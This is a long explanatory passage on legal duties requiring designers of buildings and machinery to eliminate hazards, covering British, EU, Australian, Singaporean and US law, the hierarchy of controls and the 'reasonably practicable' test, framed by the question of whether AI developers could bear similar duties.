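# Legal duties on designers to remove hazards, and whether AI developers could be given them

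## What does it mean to put a safety duty on a designer?

A designer duty is a legal obligation on whoever designs a thing to protect the people who will later build, use or maintain it. Britain created such duties for the designers of industrial machinery in 1974, and European countries extended the idea to construction projects in the 1990s. Most workplace safety law instead binds the employer, who controls the workplace but usually did not design it. Whether the companies that develop AI models could be given a designer duty depends first on what it requires of an architect or an engineer.

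A warehouse might have a roof light, a translucent panel that sits flush with the roof and lets in daylight. Some years after the building opens, a worker goes up to clear a gutter. The panel will not hold his weight, but someone has painted over it, so it looks like the sheets around it. According to *Fragile surfaces*, guidance from Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), falls through fragile surfaces account for 22% of fatal falls from height in the construction industry. Fibre-cement roofs and roof lights are the main causes, and people on short maintenance and cleaning jobs suffer more than their share of the injuries.

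The worker's employer can do more than put up a warning sign. HSE tells employers to keep people off the roof where possible, for instance by having them work from a platform underneath, and otherwise to use guard rails, staging and nets. But these measures leave the roof fragile, so the employer has to arrange them again for every visit, and so does the next contractor, who may have only an hour's work to do. The architect could have lit the warehouse from windows in the walls, moved the panel away from the gutter, or chosen one strong enough to stand on. HSE's *Fragile roofs*, an information sheet for building owners, advises specifying non-fragile assemblies for new and replacement roofs.

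A hazard is something that could cause harm. A risk is the likelihood that it will, combined with how severe the harm would be. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for safety practitioners, illustrates the difference with a wet floor. Blocking off the floor makes a slip less likely, while cleaning up the spill removes the hazard and the risk with it. On the warehouse roof, the fragile panel is the hazard, and the risk depends on how often people walk near it and how far they would fall. A sign lowers the risk if people read it, but using a panel that holds a person's weight removes the hazard.

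The risk that remains after a designer has done what the law requires is called the residual risk. It is rarely zero, and somebody else has to manage it. For example, a worker can still fall off the edge of the roof, and the architect may have good reasons to keep a fragile roof light. DIOHAS's *Roof-lights and Fragile Roofing Materials*, guidance written for designers, describes roof lights as economic, sustainable and attractive, and advises against eliminating them "purely for reasons of safety". It also advises designers to mark the fragile ones on their drawings, so that people who work on the building later know where they are.

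### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank protective measures in an order called the hierarchy of controls. The version in *Hierarchy of Controls*, by NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, has five levels. The table applies them to the roof light.

| Level | What it means | On the warehouse roof | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Light the building through its walls | Architect |
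| Substitution | Use something less dangerous | Fit a panel that bears a person's weight | Architect, or the owner at re-roofing |
| Engineering controls | Keep people and hazard physically apart | Fix rails or mesh around the panel | Architect; a contractor can add temporary rails and nets |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Post notices, train the crew, limit who goes up | Employer |
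| Personal protective equipment | Equip the individual | Issue a harness and line | Employer |

NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they work without much human effort, while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A solid panel protects even a tired cleaner who missed the training session. But the ranking is only a rule of thumb for any particular measure. A substitute can bring new dangers, as NIOSH warns, and a properly rigged net is better than a "non-fragile" panel that has gone brittle in the sun. British construction law shortens the order to three steps: eliminate the hazard, reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, then control the risk that is left. Doing as much of this as possible during design is called prevention through design.

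The last column of the table shows why designers matter. The architect controls most of the strongest measures, so a law that binds only employers mostly covers the weaker ones.

### How the law moved upstream

Britain adopted this idea as part of a much larger overhaul of its safety law. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. At the time, about 1,000 people a year were killed at work in Britain and about half a million were injured. Robens was a contentious choice, because the tribunal on the Aberfan colliery-tip disaster of 1966 had been highly critical of both him and the Coal Board (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*).

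The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), is usually called the Robens report. It first criticized the amount of law. Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules under them, including regulations for cutting files by hand and for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. New regulations had recently taken five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. The rules also missed most of what was hurting people. When factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966, they could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations.

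The inspectors put most of those accidents down to working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee went further and named apathy as the most important single reason for accidents at work. Ashton notes that some readers took this as blaming the victims. He reads it as a claim about shared responsibility, and the text supports him because the committee placed the primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Designers can be among those who create the risks.

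The committee proposed a single Act that would set out basic duties in general terms. Regulations under it would, wherever practicable, state the objective and leave the method to codes and standards that experts could revise quickly. This would avoid the problem that rules prescribing a method go out of date, but the committee knew that stating only a goal leaves people unsure what they have to do. It pointed to the asbestos regulations of 1969 as a workable compromise. They required employers to keep dangerous dust away from workers, and the inspectorate published separate guidance, with figures, on how it would interpret that requirement.

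The Robens report discusses design in only a few pages, but they contain most of the later argument. The committee observed that the law placed many obligations on employers who used machinery and very few on the people who designed and made it, which it called unfair. It wanted firms buying new machines to be confident that they would not have to spend money making safe "dangerous parts which could have been eliminated by design". Sweden and West Germany already required manufacturers to make equipment safe before they sold it.

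The committee also listed possible problems with a general duty on designers. A designer may be unable to predict what a court will later call dangerous. An inspector is in an awkward position when a manufacturer asks for advice and large development costs depend on the answer. Enforcement is hard until the equipment has injured someone, and a poorly designed rule could slow innovation. The committee thought these problems were manageable because industry already had many technical standards that could make a broad duty more specific. That argument is stronger for boilers and cranes, which engineers had been standardising for decades, than for new technologies.

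Parliament largely followed this advice in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 6, anyone who designs an article for use at work must ensure that it is safe, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In British law that phrase requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The designer must also arrange the necessary testing, provide information for users, and carry out any research needed to discover risks and to eliminate or minimise them. Because of this research duty, a designer who has never looked for a danger cannot simply plead ignorance of it.

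Section 6 originally covered articles only when they were "properly used", which excluded use by a worker who disregarded the instructions. Parliament later rewrote the section, which now requires an article to be safe whenever someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. It does not cover dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and, as before, each person's duty covers only matters within their control.

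All of this concerned plant and equipment. The architect of the warehouse was in a different position, and the change there came from Brussels. In 1989 the Council of the European Communities adopted Directive 89/391/EEC, the framework for workplace safety across what is now the European Union. (A directive obliges member states to achieve a result through their own legislation.) Article 6 contains nine general principles of prevention:

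1. avoid risks;
2. evaluate the risks that cannot be avoided;
3. combat risks at source;
4. adapt the work to the individual;
5. adapt to technical progress;
6. replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or the less dangerous;
7. develop a coherent overall prevention policy;
8. put collective protection before individual protection;
9. give workers appropriate instructions.

The principles clearly resemble the hierarchy of controls, with avoidance at the top and instructions at the bottom, although several of them describe how to manage safety and do not rank anything. They were also binding only on employers.

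Three years later Directive 92/57/EEC applied the principles to the design of construction projects. The Council stated in the preamble that unsatisfactory architectural or organisational choices, or poor planning before work began, had "played a role" in more than half of the accidents on the Community's building sites. The Council used this figure to justify imposing duties before construction starts, though it covers scheduling and organisation as well as architects' decisions, so we can't tell from it how many accidents better design would have prevented. Article 4 requires the "project supervisor", or where appropriate the client, to take account of the general principles of prevention while designing and preparing the project. A project supervisor is someone who acts for the client and is responsible for the design, the construction work or its supervision. Where more than one contractor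 will be on site, the client or supervisor must also appoint safety coordinators. One of their jobs is to prepare a file of safety information for later work on the building, from which our gutter cleaner's employer ought to learn about the fragile panel.

Martínez Aires, Rubio Gámez and Gibb, in *Prevention through Design*, describe the 1992 directive as the first explicit legislation to impose particular duties on designers, who in many countries had previously had only some responsibilities under common law. They are writing about construction, and Britain's machine designers already had duties under section 6. The directive's phrase "take account of" is fairly weak, though, and member states had to decide what it required. Denmark and France had national laws in place in 1994, and Italy and Greece followed in 1996. Britain introduced the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations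 1994, or CDM Regulations, and replaced them in 2007 and again in 2015. "Designer" has a broad meaning under the current regulations. *Industry guidance for designers* (2015), from the construction industry's training board, CITB, counts surveyors, specifiers and some tradespeople as designers, alongside architects and engineers.

### The economic case

Apart from fairness, the argument for designer duties is about who can prevent an injury most cheaply and who pays if nobody does. NIOSH observes that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options during development, but can be the hardest to adopt once a process exists. As an invented example, suppose stronger panels add £2,000 to the cost of the warehouse roof, while ordinary panels require £300 of platforms and nets at each maintenance visit. Two visits a year for 25 years would cost £15,000, assuming every contractor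 spends the money. A contractor who leaves out the platforms and nets can charge less, and will sometimes win the job for that reason.

The £2,000 makes the architect's design look expensive when the client compares quotes, while the £15,000 and the broken back fall on other people years later. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Contractors work from the finished drawing, so by the time they are on the roof they can only choose whether to protect people from the panel.

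In principle, a market could fix this without any law if clients knew about the hazard and kept the building long enough to benefit, and if contractors noticed the danger before they bid. A client who intends to own the warehouse for 25 years should be glad to pay £2,000 to save £15,000, and contractors could charge more to work on dangerous buildings, which would alert the architect to the problem. But many clients build to sell, and the worker who suffers the worst of the harm has no say when the client and architect agree the design.

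The United States is an example of how designers behave without a legal safety duty. Behm (2006), in *An analysis of construction accidents from a design perspective*, reported that American architects and engineers were reluctant to design for construction workers' safety and had no legal, contractual or regulatory reason to do so. Federal rules put that responsibility on the construction firm. Designers also feared that any attention to worker safety would invite lawsuits from injured workers. Some of the measures they passed up were simple, such as making a parapet at least 42 inches high so that it also serves as a permanent guard rail for anyone working on the roof.

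The designer is not the best person to deal with every hazard. An architect may not know which crane the contractor will bring or in what order a crew will do its work. A contractor who believes that the designer has taken care of safety may also take less care. The economic argument therefore supports a duty on designers, in addition to the employer's, for the hazards they can foresee and change. British and European law both roughly follow this approach. Directive 92/57/EEC leaves employers' responsibility intact, and section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets a designer pass on part of the duty if the customer promises in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe.

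### Terms for AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text and produces text in response. During training, the program works through huge amounts of data and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its results. Engineers run this process but do not set the weights by hand. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions politely, write better legal English or refuse certain requests.

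A system is the model plus everything that makes it usable: the screen a person types into, standing instructions, filters on what goes in and comes out, and any tools the model can operate, such as a web browser. Several quite different systems can use the same model.

The developer trains or modifies a model, and the deployer puts a system built on it to use. If a software company trains a language model and a bank uses it to answer customers' questions, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both. If the bank fine-tunes the model for its own use, it also becomes a developer of the modified version. Deployment means making a model available to the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff, so a model can be deployed months before the public hears of it.

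## What must designers of buildings and machines do by law?

The main safety duty on building designers in Great Britain is regulation 9 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*. It applies to projects of all sizes, from loft conversions to hospitals. The Health and Safety Executive's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015) explains how to comply. Designers may comply in other ways, but following the guidance is normally enough.

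### Regulation 9, clause by clause

Under the first clause, a designer must not start work until satisfied that the client knows the duties that clients have under the regulations. This matters for hazards because the client sets the budget and the deadline. Someone commissioning their first building may not know that they have legal duties. The designer can cover these duties in an ordinary early meeting. HSE expects an inexperienced client to need more advice than a property company.

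The regulation's core duties apply when a designer prepares or changes a design. The designer must eliminate foreseeable risks to certain people's health or safety as far as is "reasonably practicable", the same limit as in section 6 of the 1974 Act. The designer must also take account of the general principles of prevention, which come from the 1989 directive, and use the "pre-construction information", meaning whatever the client already knows or could reasonably find out about the site, such as where there is asbestos.

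According to HSE, designers can usually ignore insignificant risks and those of routine building work, unless the design makes them worse. Bricklaying always involves lifting, so an architect need not mention the risk from it. But an architect who specifies blocks weighing more than 20 kg makes that risk worse, and CITB lists such blocks among the things to specify only if they are unavoidable.

If the designer cannot eliminate a risk, they must reduce it or, failing that, control it through later design work, so far as is reasonably practicable. They must also tell the principal designer about the risk and make sure the project's health and safety file covers it.

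The drafting leaves a small gap. The duty to eliminate a risk stops where elimination is no longer reasonably practicable, but the duty to reduce it starts only where elimination is "not possible". Read literally, a designer would owe nothing further for a risk that could be removed only at absurd expense. In its guidance for principal designers, HSE instead treats disproportionate cost as one reason why elimination may not be possible, along with planning restrictions and aesthetics. Accepting aesthetics as a reason is generous to architects, but HSE still expects them to reduce the risk by some other means.

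The final clause requires the designer to take all reasonable steps to supply enough information with the design for clients, contractors and other designers to carry out their own duties. CITB advises designers to concentrate on risks that are unusual, hard to manage or not obvious to a competent contractor, such as a wall that becomes unstable during nearby work unless it is propped. It suggests putting information that people on site need on the drawings rather than in the margin notes of a specification.

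The regulation protects anyone who carries out construction work or could be affected by it, including pedestrians walking past the scaffolding. It also protects people who maintain or clean the structure and, if it is a workplace, people who use it. Construction work includes demolition, so an architect's duty extends to the workers who eventually demolish the building.

The main people this duty leaves out are those who use buildings that are not workplaces. The architect of a house has this duty to the roofer and the window cleaner, but not to the family who will live there. Residents have some protection from other laws, such as building regulations and, for tall blocks of flats, the Building Safety Act 2022.

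### Who counts as a designer

A designer is anyone, whatever their profession, who prepares or modifies a design in the course of a business, or instructs someone under their control to do so. Designs include drawings, specifications, calculations and lists of materials. A builder who chooses the size of the joists is therefore a designer for that decision. The definition excludes homeowners who sketch their own new kitchen, because they aren't doing it as part of a business.

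Choosing a product also counts as design. An architect who picks a standard window from a catalogue knows where it will go and has to think about how someone will install and clean it. According to CITB, the window's manufacturer is a designer under these regulations only if it develops the detailed design of a window for that particular building.

Officials can become designers without intending to. A council officer who applies the building regulations only constrains the design. But HSE warns that an official who goes beyond what the law requires may take on a designer's duties. An example is an official who insists that a flat roof have no edge protection when planning policy gives no basis for insisting on this.

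The duties begin with the first concept sketches and cover competition entries and bids for grants, whether or not the project has funding or planning permission. If a foreign firm prepares the design, whoever commissioned it must ensure that it complies with regulation 9, provided that they are established in Great Britain. If they are not, the client must ensure this, unless the client is a householder.

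### The client, the principal designer and the file

Designers need time and information to remove hazards, so the regulations require clients to allow enough time and other resources, to hand over the pre-construction information as soon as is practicable, and to ensure that a contractor draws up a safety plan before building work starts. When the client is a householder, these duties normally pass to the contractor.

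Clients must notify HSE, or the rail or nuclear regulator where appropriate, of any project that will either take more than 500 person-days or last more than 30 working days with more than 20 people working at once at some point. Under Schedule 1 of the regulations, the notice must include names, addresses, dates and the expected number of workers and contractors, but nothing about hazards in the design. The client does not have to wait for approval.

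If more than one contractor is likely to work on a project, the client must appoint a principal designer in writing. The principal designer must be a designer, either a person or a firm, with control over the phase before construction. They plan and coordinate safety during that phase and must ensure that the other designers comply with regulation 9. Coordination is needed because two sensible designs can be dangerous in combination. For example, a structural engineer's beam and a services engineer's duct may each be fine alone but together leave a fitter with no safe way to reach a valve.

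The deadline for appointing a principal designer could be stricter. HSE recommends making the appointment at the concept stage if practicable, but the final deadline in the regulations is the start of construction, when the important decisions may be months old. A commercial client who appoints nobody must perform the principal designer's duties itself.

On the same projects, the principal designer prepares a health and safety file for the people who will later work on the building. CITB suggests including hazards that remain, safe working loads for floors and roofs, hazardous materials, and instructions for removing heavy equipment. It advises leaving out documents that won't help anyone plan future work, such as the contracts. The client keeps the file available and must pass it on when selling the building. A job with only one contractor needs no file, even if the building will be dangerous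 to maintain.

### An example: air conditioning on a flat roof

Suppose an architect is designing a three-storey office. The first sketch has air-conditioning units on a flat roof with an edge only a few inches high, and a technician will have to service them several times a year.

The architect first checks that the client knows its duties, and asks about the site because its conditions affect what is practicable. There may be plenty of room in a yard behind the building, or the building may fill its plot and the neighbours may already be complaining about noise.

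The next step is to try to eliminate the work at height. HSE uses the same example and suggests moving the equipment to the ground, so that nobody has to climb up to install or service it. The units might then take up parking spaces and need longer pipes. The move removes the most frequent reason for going onto the roof, but the unprotected edge is still a hazard to anyone who goes up for another reason, such as clearing the roof drains.

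If the units have to stay on the roof, the architect can raise the parapet, the low wall around the edge, to Behm's guard-rail height of 42 inches (about 1.07 metres). This protects the technician, the drain cleaner and whoever replaces the roof in twenty years, without any of them having to remember anything. CITB describes a high parapet as eliminating the risk of falls, whereas HSE classes a barrier around the roof as reducing or controlling the risk. HSE's label is more accurate because the drop is still there, but a permanent wall comes close to elimination in practice. HSE also suggests enclosing the equipment in a small building on the roof.

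Anchor points are usually cheaper. The technician wears a harness and clips it to a fixed point or to a cable along the roof. This protects only people who have a harness, know how to use it and put it on, and somebody has to keep inspecting the anchors. The general principles put collective protection before individual protection, so CITB recommends fixed barriers over cables. Anchors might still be a reasonable choice for a part of the roof that people rarely visit. If people only occasionally need to reach an area and can do so from a mobile platform, CITB suggests working out whether any permanent access system is worth the expense.

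The weakest option is to keep the low edge, mark it on the drawings and write a warning in the file. An architect who did only this would probably breach regulation 9, because designers have a duty to reduce the risk as well as to inform people about it. CITB includes roof equipment without safe access in its "red list" of things to eliminate from a project where possible. The file still needs some information if the architect chooses a better option. Even with a high parapet, the next owner will want to know how much weight the roof can take and how to get a worn-out unit over the wall.

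Regulation 9 does not specify which of these the architect must choose. If there is an empty yard behind the building, the architect would find it hard to justify leaving the units on the roof. If the site has no spare ground, the parapet is a good solution, and the architect would need a convincing reason to use anchors instead.

### Products used at work

The air-conditioning unit also has a designer, whose decisions determine whether a technician can reach the filter without putting a hand near the fan. That designer usually knows nothing about the roof. Product law differs from construction law because it applies to things that many strangers will use in many places. The table compares three versions of product law.

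| | Section 6, Great Britain | Section 22, Australia | Machinery Regulation, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Articles for use at work; fairground equipment | Plant, substances and structures for workplaces | Machinery and related products |
| Order of measures | No ranking | Eliminate risks, then minimise them | Safe design, then protective measures, then information |
| Limit | What is reasonably practicable | What is reasonably practicable | What is possible, given the state of the art |
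| Unintended use | Covered if reasonably foreseeable | Mainly covers use for the designed purpose and related activities | Covers reasonably foreseeable misuse |

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to manufacturers, importers and suppliers as well as designers. An importer has the duty even if a foreign company made the design decisions. The duty covers any "article", which means plant designed for people to use at work or any component of that plant. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes plant as machinery, equipment or appliances. This description fits a lathe much better than a computer program. Designers do not have to repeat other people's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results.

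Section 6 is less strict than regulation 9 in one important respect. A court deciding whether an article was safe enough must consider any relevant information or advice the designer provided. A good manual can therefore help to satisfy the main duty, whereas regulation 9 requires the designer to provide information in addition to a safer design. But if somebody later discovers that an article poses a serious risk, section 6 requires the designer to take the necessary steps, so far as is reasonably practicable, to get revised information to the people it supplied. Regulation 9 contains no duty to send warnings after the building is finished.

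Much of this now matters less for new machines. HSE explains that section 6 applies only where no more specific product law does, and the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations cover most new machinery. Section 6 still applies to distributors, hire firms, second-hand equipment and fairground rides.

Australia puts products and buildings under the same duty. Section 22 of Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025) applies to anyone whose business designs plant, a substance or a structure that people could reasonably be expected to use at a workplace. The duty protects people who make, build, use, store, repair or dismantle these things, as well as people nearby. The designer must do any necessary testing and pass on the results, along with the design's purposes and the conditions for using it safely. Anyone who later works with the product can ask for current information.

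The bill and its accompanying regulations are templates and bind people only where a state, a territory or the federal government has enacted a version of them. Regulation 295 requires the designer of a structure to give a safety report to whoever commissioned the work, according to Acumen's *Safety in design FAQs*, a guide for Australian architects.

The British and Australian laws also differ on contracts. Section 6 lets a designer pass part of the duty to a customer who makes a written promise. Under the Australian model, several people can share a duty, each to the extent that they can influence and control the matter. An agreement that claims to remove someone's control does not reduce their duty, so a powerful designer cannot easily use contract terms to shift responsibility to its customers.

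### Machinery and machine learning

Machine designers around the world use ISO 12100, a standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. Its three steps, in order, are inherently safe design, guards and other protective devices, and information for users. The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery makes almost the same sequence a legal requirement.

The manufacturer of a machine that presses cardboard into boxes, for example, must begin with a risk assessment. It must cover predictable misuse as well as intended use, such as someone reaching in to free a jammed box. The manufacturer might first narrow the opening so that a hand does not fit, or reduce the force of the press. If the press could still crush a finger, the next step is a guard that stops the machine when someone opens it. The manufacturer turns to warnings, training and gloves only after these steps. An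 emergency stop button doesn't change this order, because the regulation treats it as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

The regulation has no general exception for cost. If the state of the art makes one of its objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer must still get as close to it as possible.

It also contains some of the first design duties written specifically for machine learning. They cover machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a robot arm whose camera system learns to recognise people and stops the arm when somebody comes too close. The risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must not change its own settings or rules while learning if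 the change could lead to a hazardous situation. It must always be possible to correct the machine. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

Most of these rules put limits around the machine-learning component and do not tell a manufacturer how to train, for example, a camera system that never mistakes a person for a pallet. In the terms of ISO 12100, they are closer to a guard than to inherently safe design. Lawmakers seem to have been aware of this difficulty, because only six categories of machinery need compulsory third-party assessment and, as the European Parliament's summary shows, two of them are for machine learning that performs a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. An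 AI model that only schedules the factory's orders is in neither category.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The rules on AI will then change again. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped most of the EU's AI Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide that reproduces the text. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German organisation that works on safety standards, reports that this change was a late and contentious amendment. Its effect is hard to judge yet because, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out, it will depend on what the Commission writes.

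### Singapore and the United States

Legal duties on designers have spread beyond Europe. The Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) lists Australia and New Zealand among the places that followed the European directives, and dates similar laws to 2015 in Singapore and 2016 in South Korea.

Singapore's government published voluntary design-for-safety guidelines in 2008. The Ministry of Manpower's *Gazette of the Workplace Safety and Health (Design for Safety) Regulations* (2015) reports that major property developers began to adopt them. The government wanted wider improvement, so it made the practice compulsory. The *Workplace Safety and Health (Design for Safety) Regulations 2015* took effect in August 2016 and mainly cover projects with a contract sum of at least S$10 million, whereas Britain has no such threshold.

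The bigger difference is who has the main duty to eliminate risks. In Britain it falls on the designers, while the client makes arrangements. In Singapore the client, whom the regulations call the developer, must itself ensure that the project eliminates all foreseeable design risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The designer has a parallel duty, but when elimination isn't practicable, only has to propose a change that reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The developer must then ensure that the reduction happens, which suits projects where the client decides whether to follow the architect's recommendations.

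Singapore also requires more record-keeping. Under the 2015 regulations, the developer must hold review meetings with the designers and contractors to identify design risks and discuss how to remove them. The developer must also keep a register that records each meeting and every foreseeable risk that it was not reasonably practicable to eliminate. Inspectors can demand to see the register, and it goes to the next owner when the developer sells. A developer can delegate the meetings and the register to a competent professional, and is then not liable for how that person does them, but it cannot delegate the duty to eliminate risks. Breaking the main duties can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison, or both.

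The United States has no equivalent federal duty and leaves workers' safety to the construction firm that employs them. Behm reported in *An analysis of construction accidents from a design perspective* that clients who care about safety also rely on the contractor, choosing firms with good safety records and low insurance rates. The American Institute of Architects' 2004 code of ethics gave priority to the safety of the finished building and its occupants, and did not address the people who build it.

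That account is from 2006, but design-stage prevention in the United States is still largely voluntary. NIOSH promotes it but cannot require it. Building codes can require particular features, such as a guard beside equipment near the edge of a roof. Where no code applies, an American architect can leave the office roof with its low edge, and the technician's employer has to keep the technician from falling.

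## How much must a designer do?

British law requires an architect to eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The architect therefore does not have to deal with dangers that a reasonable designer would not have anticipated, or take measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. The leading cases on these two limits are about employers and mine owners, but the wording of their duties is almost the same, so a court would probably treat a designer similarly.

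### Foreseeable risks

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether a Nottinghamshire knitting factory had been "safe" under the Factories Act 1961. Mrs Baker started work there in 1971. For 18 years the machines exposed her to noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and she lost a little of her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels, but warned that this would not protect everyone.

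The Court of Appeal had awarded Mrs Baker compensation, reasoning that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. On that view, if the noise damaged her hearing, the factory was unsafe for her, whatever people believed in the 1970s. The Supreme Court overturned the award by three votes to two. Lord Mance wrote that there is "no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety", and that courts must judge it by the general knowledge and standards of the period. The code was clear official guidance, so an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s.

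But the majority held that two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, should have acted by 1985, because by early 1983 they understood that noise below the official limit would damage some workers' hearing. A company that knows more than its competitors therefore has to do more, which could discourage it from looking for dangers. The law partly offsets this by requiring every employer to keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge.

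Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that even the average employer had enough warning. The code said that some people were at risk below 90 decibels, and tables published in 1976 made it possible to estimate how many. An acoustic engineer who had advised employers agreed that he had told them how to comply with the legislation and the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. Lord Kerr thought the employers should have asked about the harm. He has a good argument on these facts, because the trial judge had found that cost was no reason to withhold ear protection. Lord Saville, in the majority, thought that the dissent relied on hindsight.

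*Baker* was a claim for compensation under an older Act. Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal considered foreseeability in a prosecution under the 1974 Act, *R v Tangerine Confectionery*, after a worker became trapped in a jelly-bean machine and died. According to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, the prosecution argued that foreseeability was relevant only to whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable. Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks* explains that the court held foreseeability was also relevant to whether there was a risk at all. But the court upheld the conviction, and New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) concluded that employers must look beyond the obvious risks. An architect who left a roof edge unguarded would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody predicted exactly how a technician would reach it.

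### Gross disproportion

The test for the second limit comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure was not reasonably practicable.

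Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board had to work out which mine roads needed shoring up, which it had not done, but it did not have to shore up every road in every mine.

The House of Lords reached a different result in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Baker*. A mine roof fell and killed a miner because of a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect. The Lords held that propping every roof in the mine was not reasonably practicable, because it would have been expensive, would not have given anything like complete protection, and might have made the miners feel safer than they were.

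An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. The gross disproportion test also requires some measures whose costs exceed their benefits. This is usually expressed as a disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, treats a measure as not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds this factor.

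HSE has no formula for setting the factor and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. Its rules of thumb, which come from nuclear safety, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Suppose the architect of the three-storey office with air-conditioning units on its roof is deciding whether to raise the low edge into a proper parapet. The parapet would cost £20,000, and the building will last 50 years. Without the parapet, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall each year. The parapet would remove that risk entirely. These figures are invented, but HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the current value of preventing a death as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices.

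| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit each year | £2,264,000 ÷ 10,000 | £226.40 |
| Benefit over 50 years, in today's money | £226.40 a year, discounted at 1.5% | £7,924 |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | £20,000 is more than £7,924 | Not required |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | £20,000 is less than 3 × £7,924 = £23,772 | Required |

The discount rate converts future benefits into today's money. HSE starts from the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, but assumes that people value safety about 2% more each year as they get richer, which leaves 1.5%. HSE uses lower rates after 30 years, so the benefit would be slightly higher than in the table.

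The parapet fails the ordinary test by a wide margin but passes the legal one. The law weights the test toward safety partly because the person doing the calculation usually pays for the measure, while somebody else might fall off the roof. Without that weighting, a designer or client could save money by choosing slightly optimistic figures.

Even with the benefit tripled, the result depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of a death were 1 in 20,000 a year, three times the benefit would be only £11,886 and the architect could leave the parapet out. HSE therefore expects people to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. The table also omits non-fatal falls, which HSE values at £45,600 each if the person misses at least seven days of work. The HSE paper *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also deducts any savings from the cost, so if the parapet let the owner do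 without harness anchors, the architect would subtract what the anchors cost.

HSE does not expect a detailed cost-benefit calculation for most decisions. If a designer produces one, HSE does not accept it as the whole argument, and it cannot justify falling below established good practice. For example, if competent architects normally provide a guard rail in a certain position, an architect who left it out could not defend the omission by showing that the rail was poor value.

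### Is the test still the law?

There is some doubt about whether the disproportion must be gross. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer can refuse a precaution only if there is "at least a substantial disproportion". In *Baker*, Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on an Act that simply required employers to do what was reasonably practicable. His remark was not necessary to the decision. Lord Dyson, who agreed with him about the outcome, expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* interprets the case as requiring some disproportion, though not a gross one. HSE still applies the gross disproportion test.

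The government may settle the matter by regulation. In November 2025 *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act. The test under these regulations would be whether a measure is proportionate to the level of risk, in line with Lord Mance's remark, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government accepted all the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

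The review was about nuclear power, but Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) reports that the Prime Minister promised to extend the review's approach to other infrastructure. If the new test applied to ordinary buildings, a client could much more easily refuse to pay £20,000 for a parapet worth £7,924.

### The burden of proof

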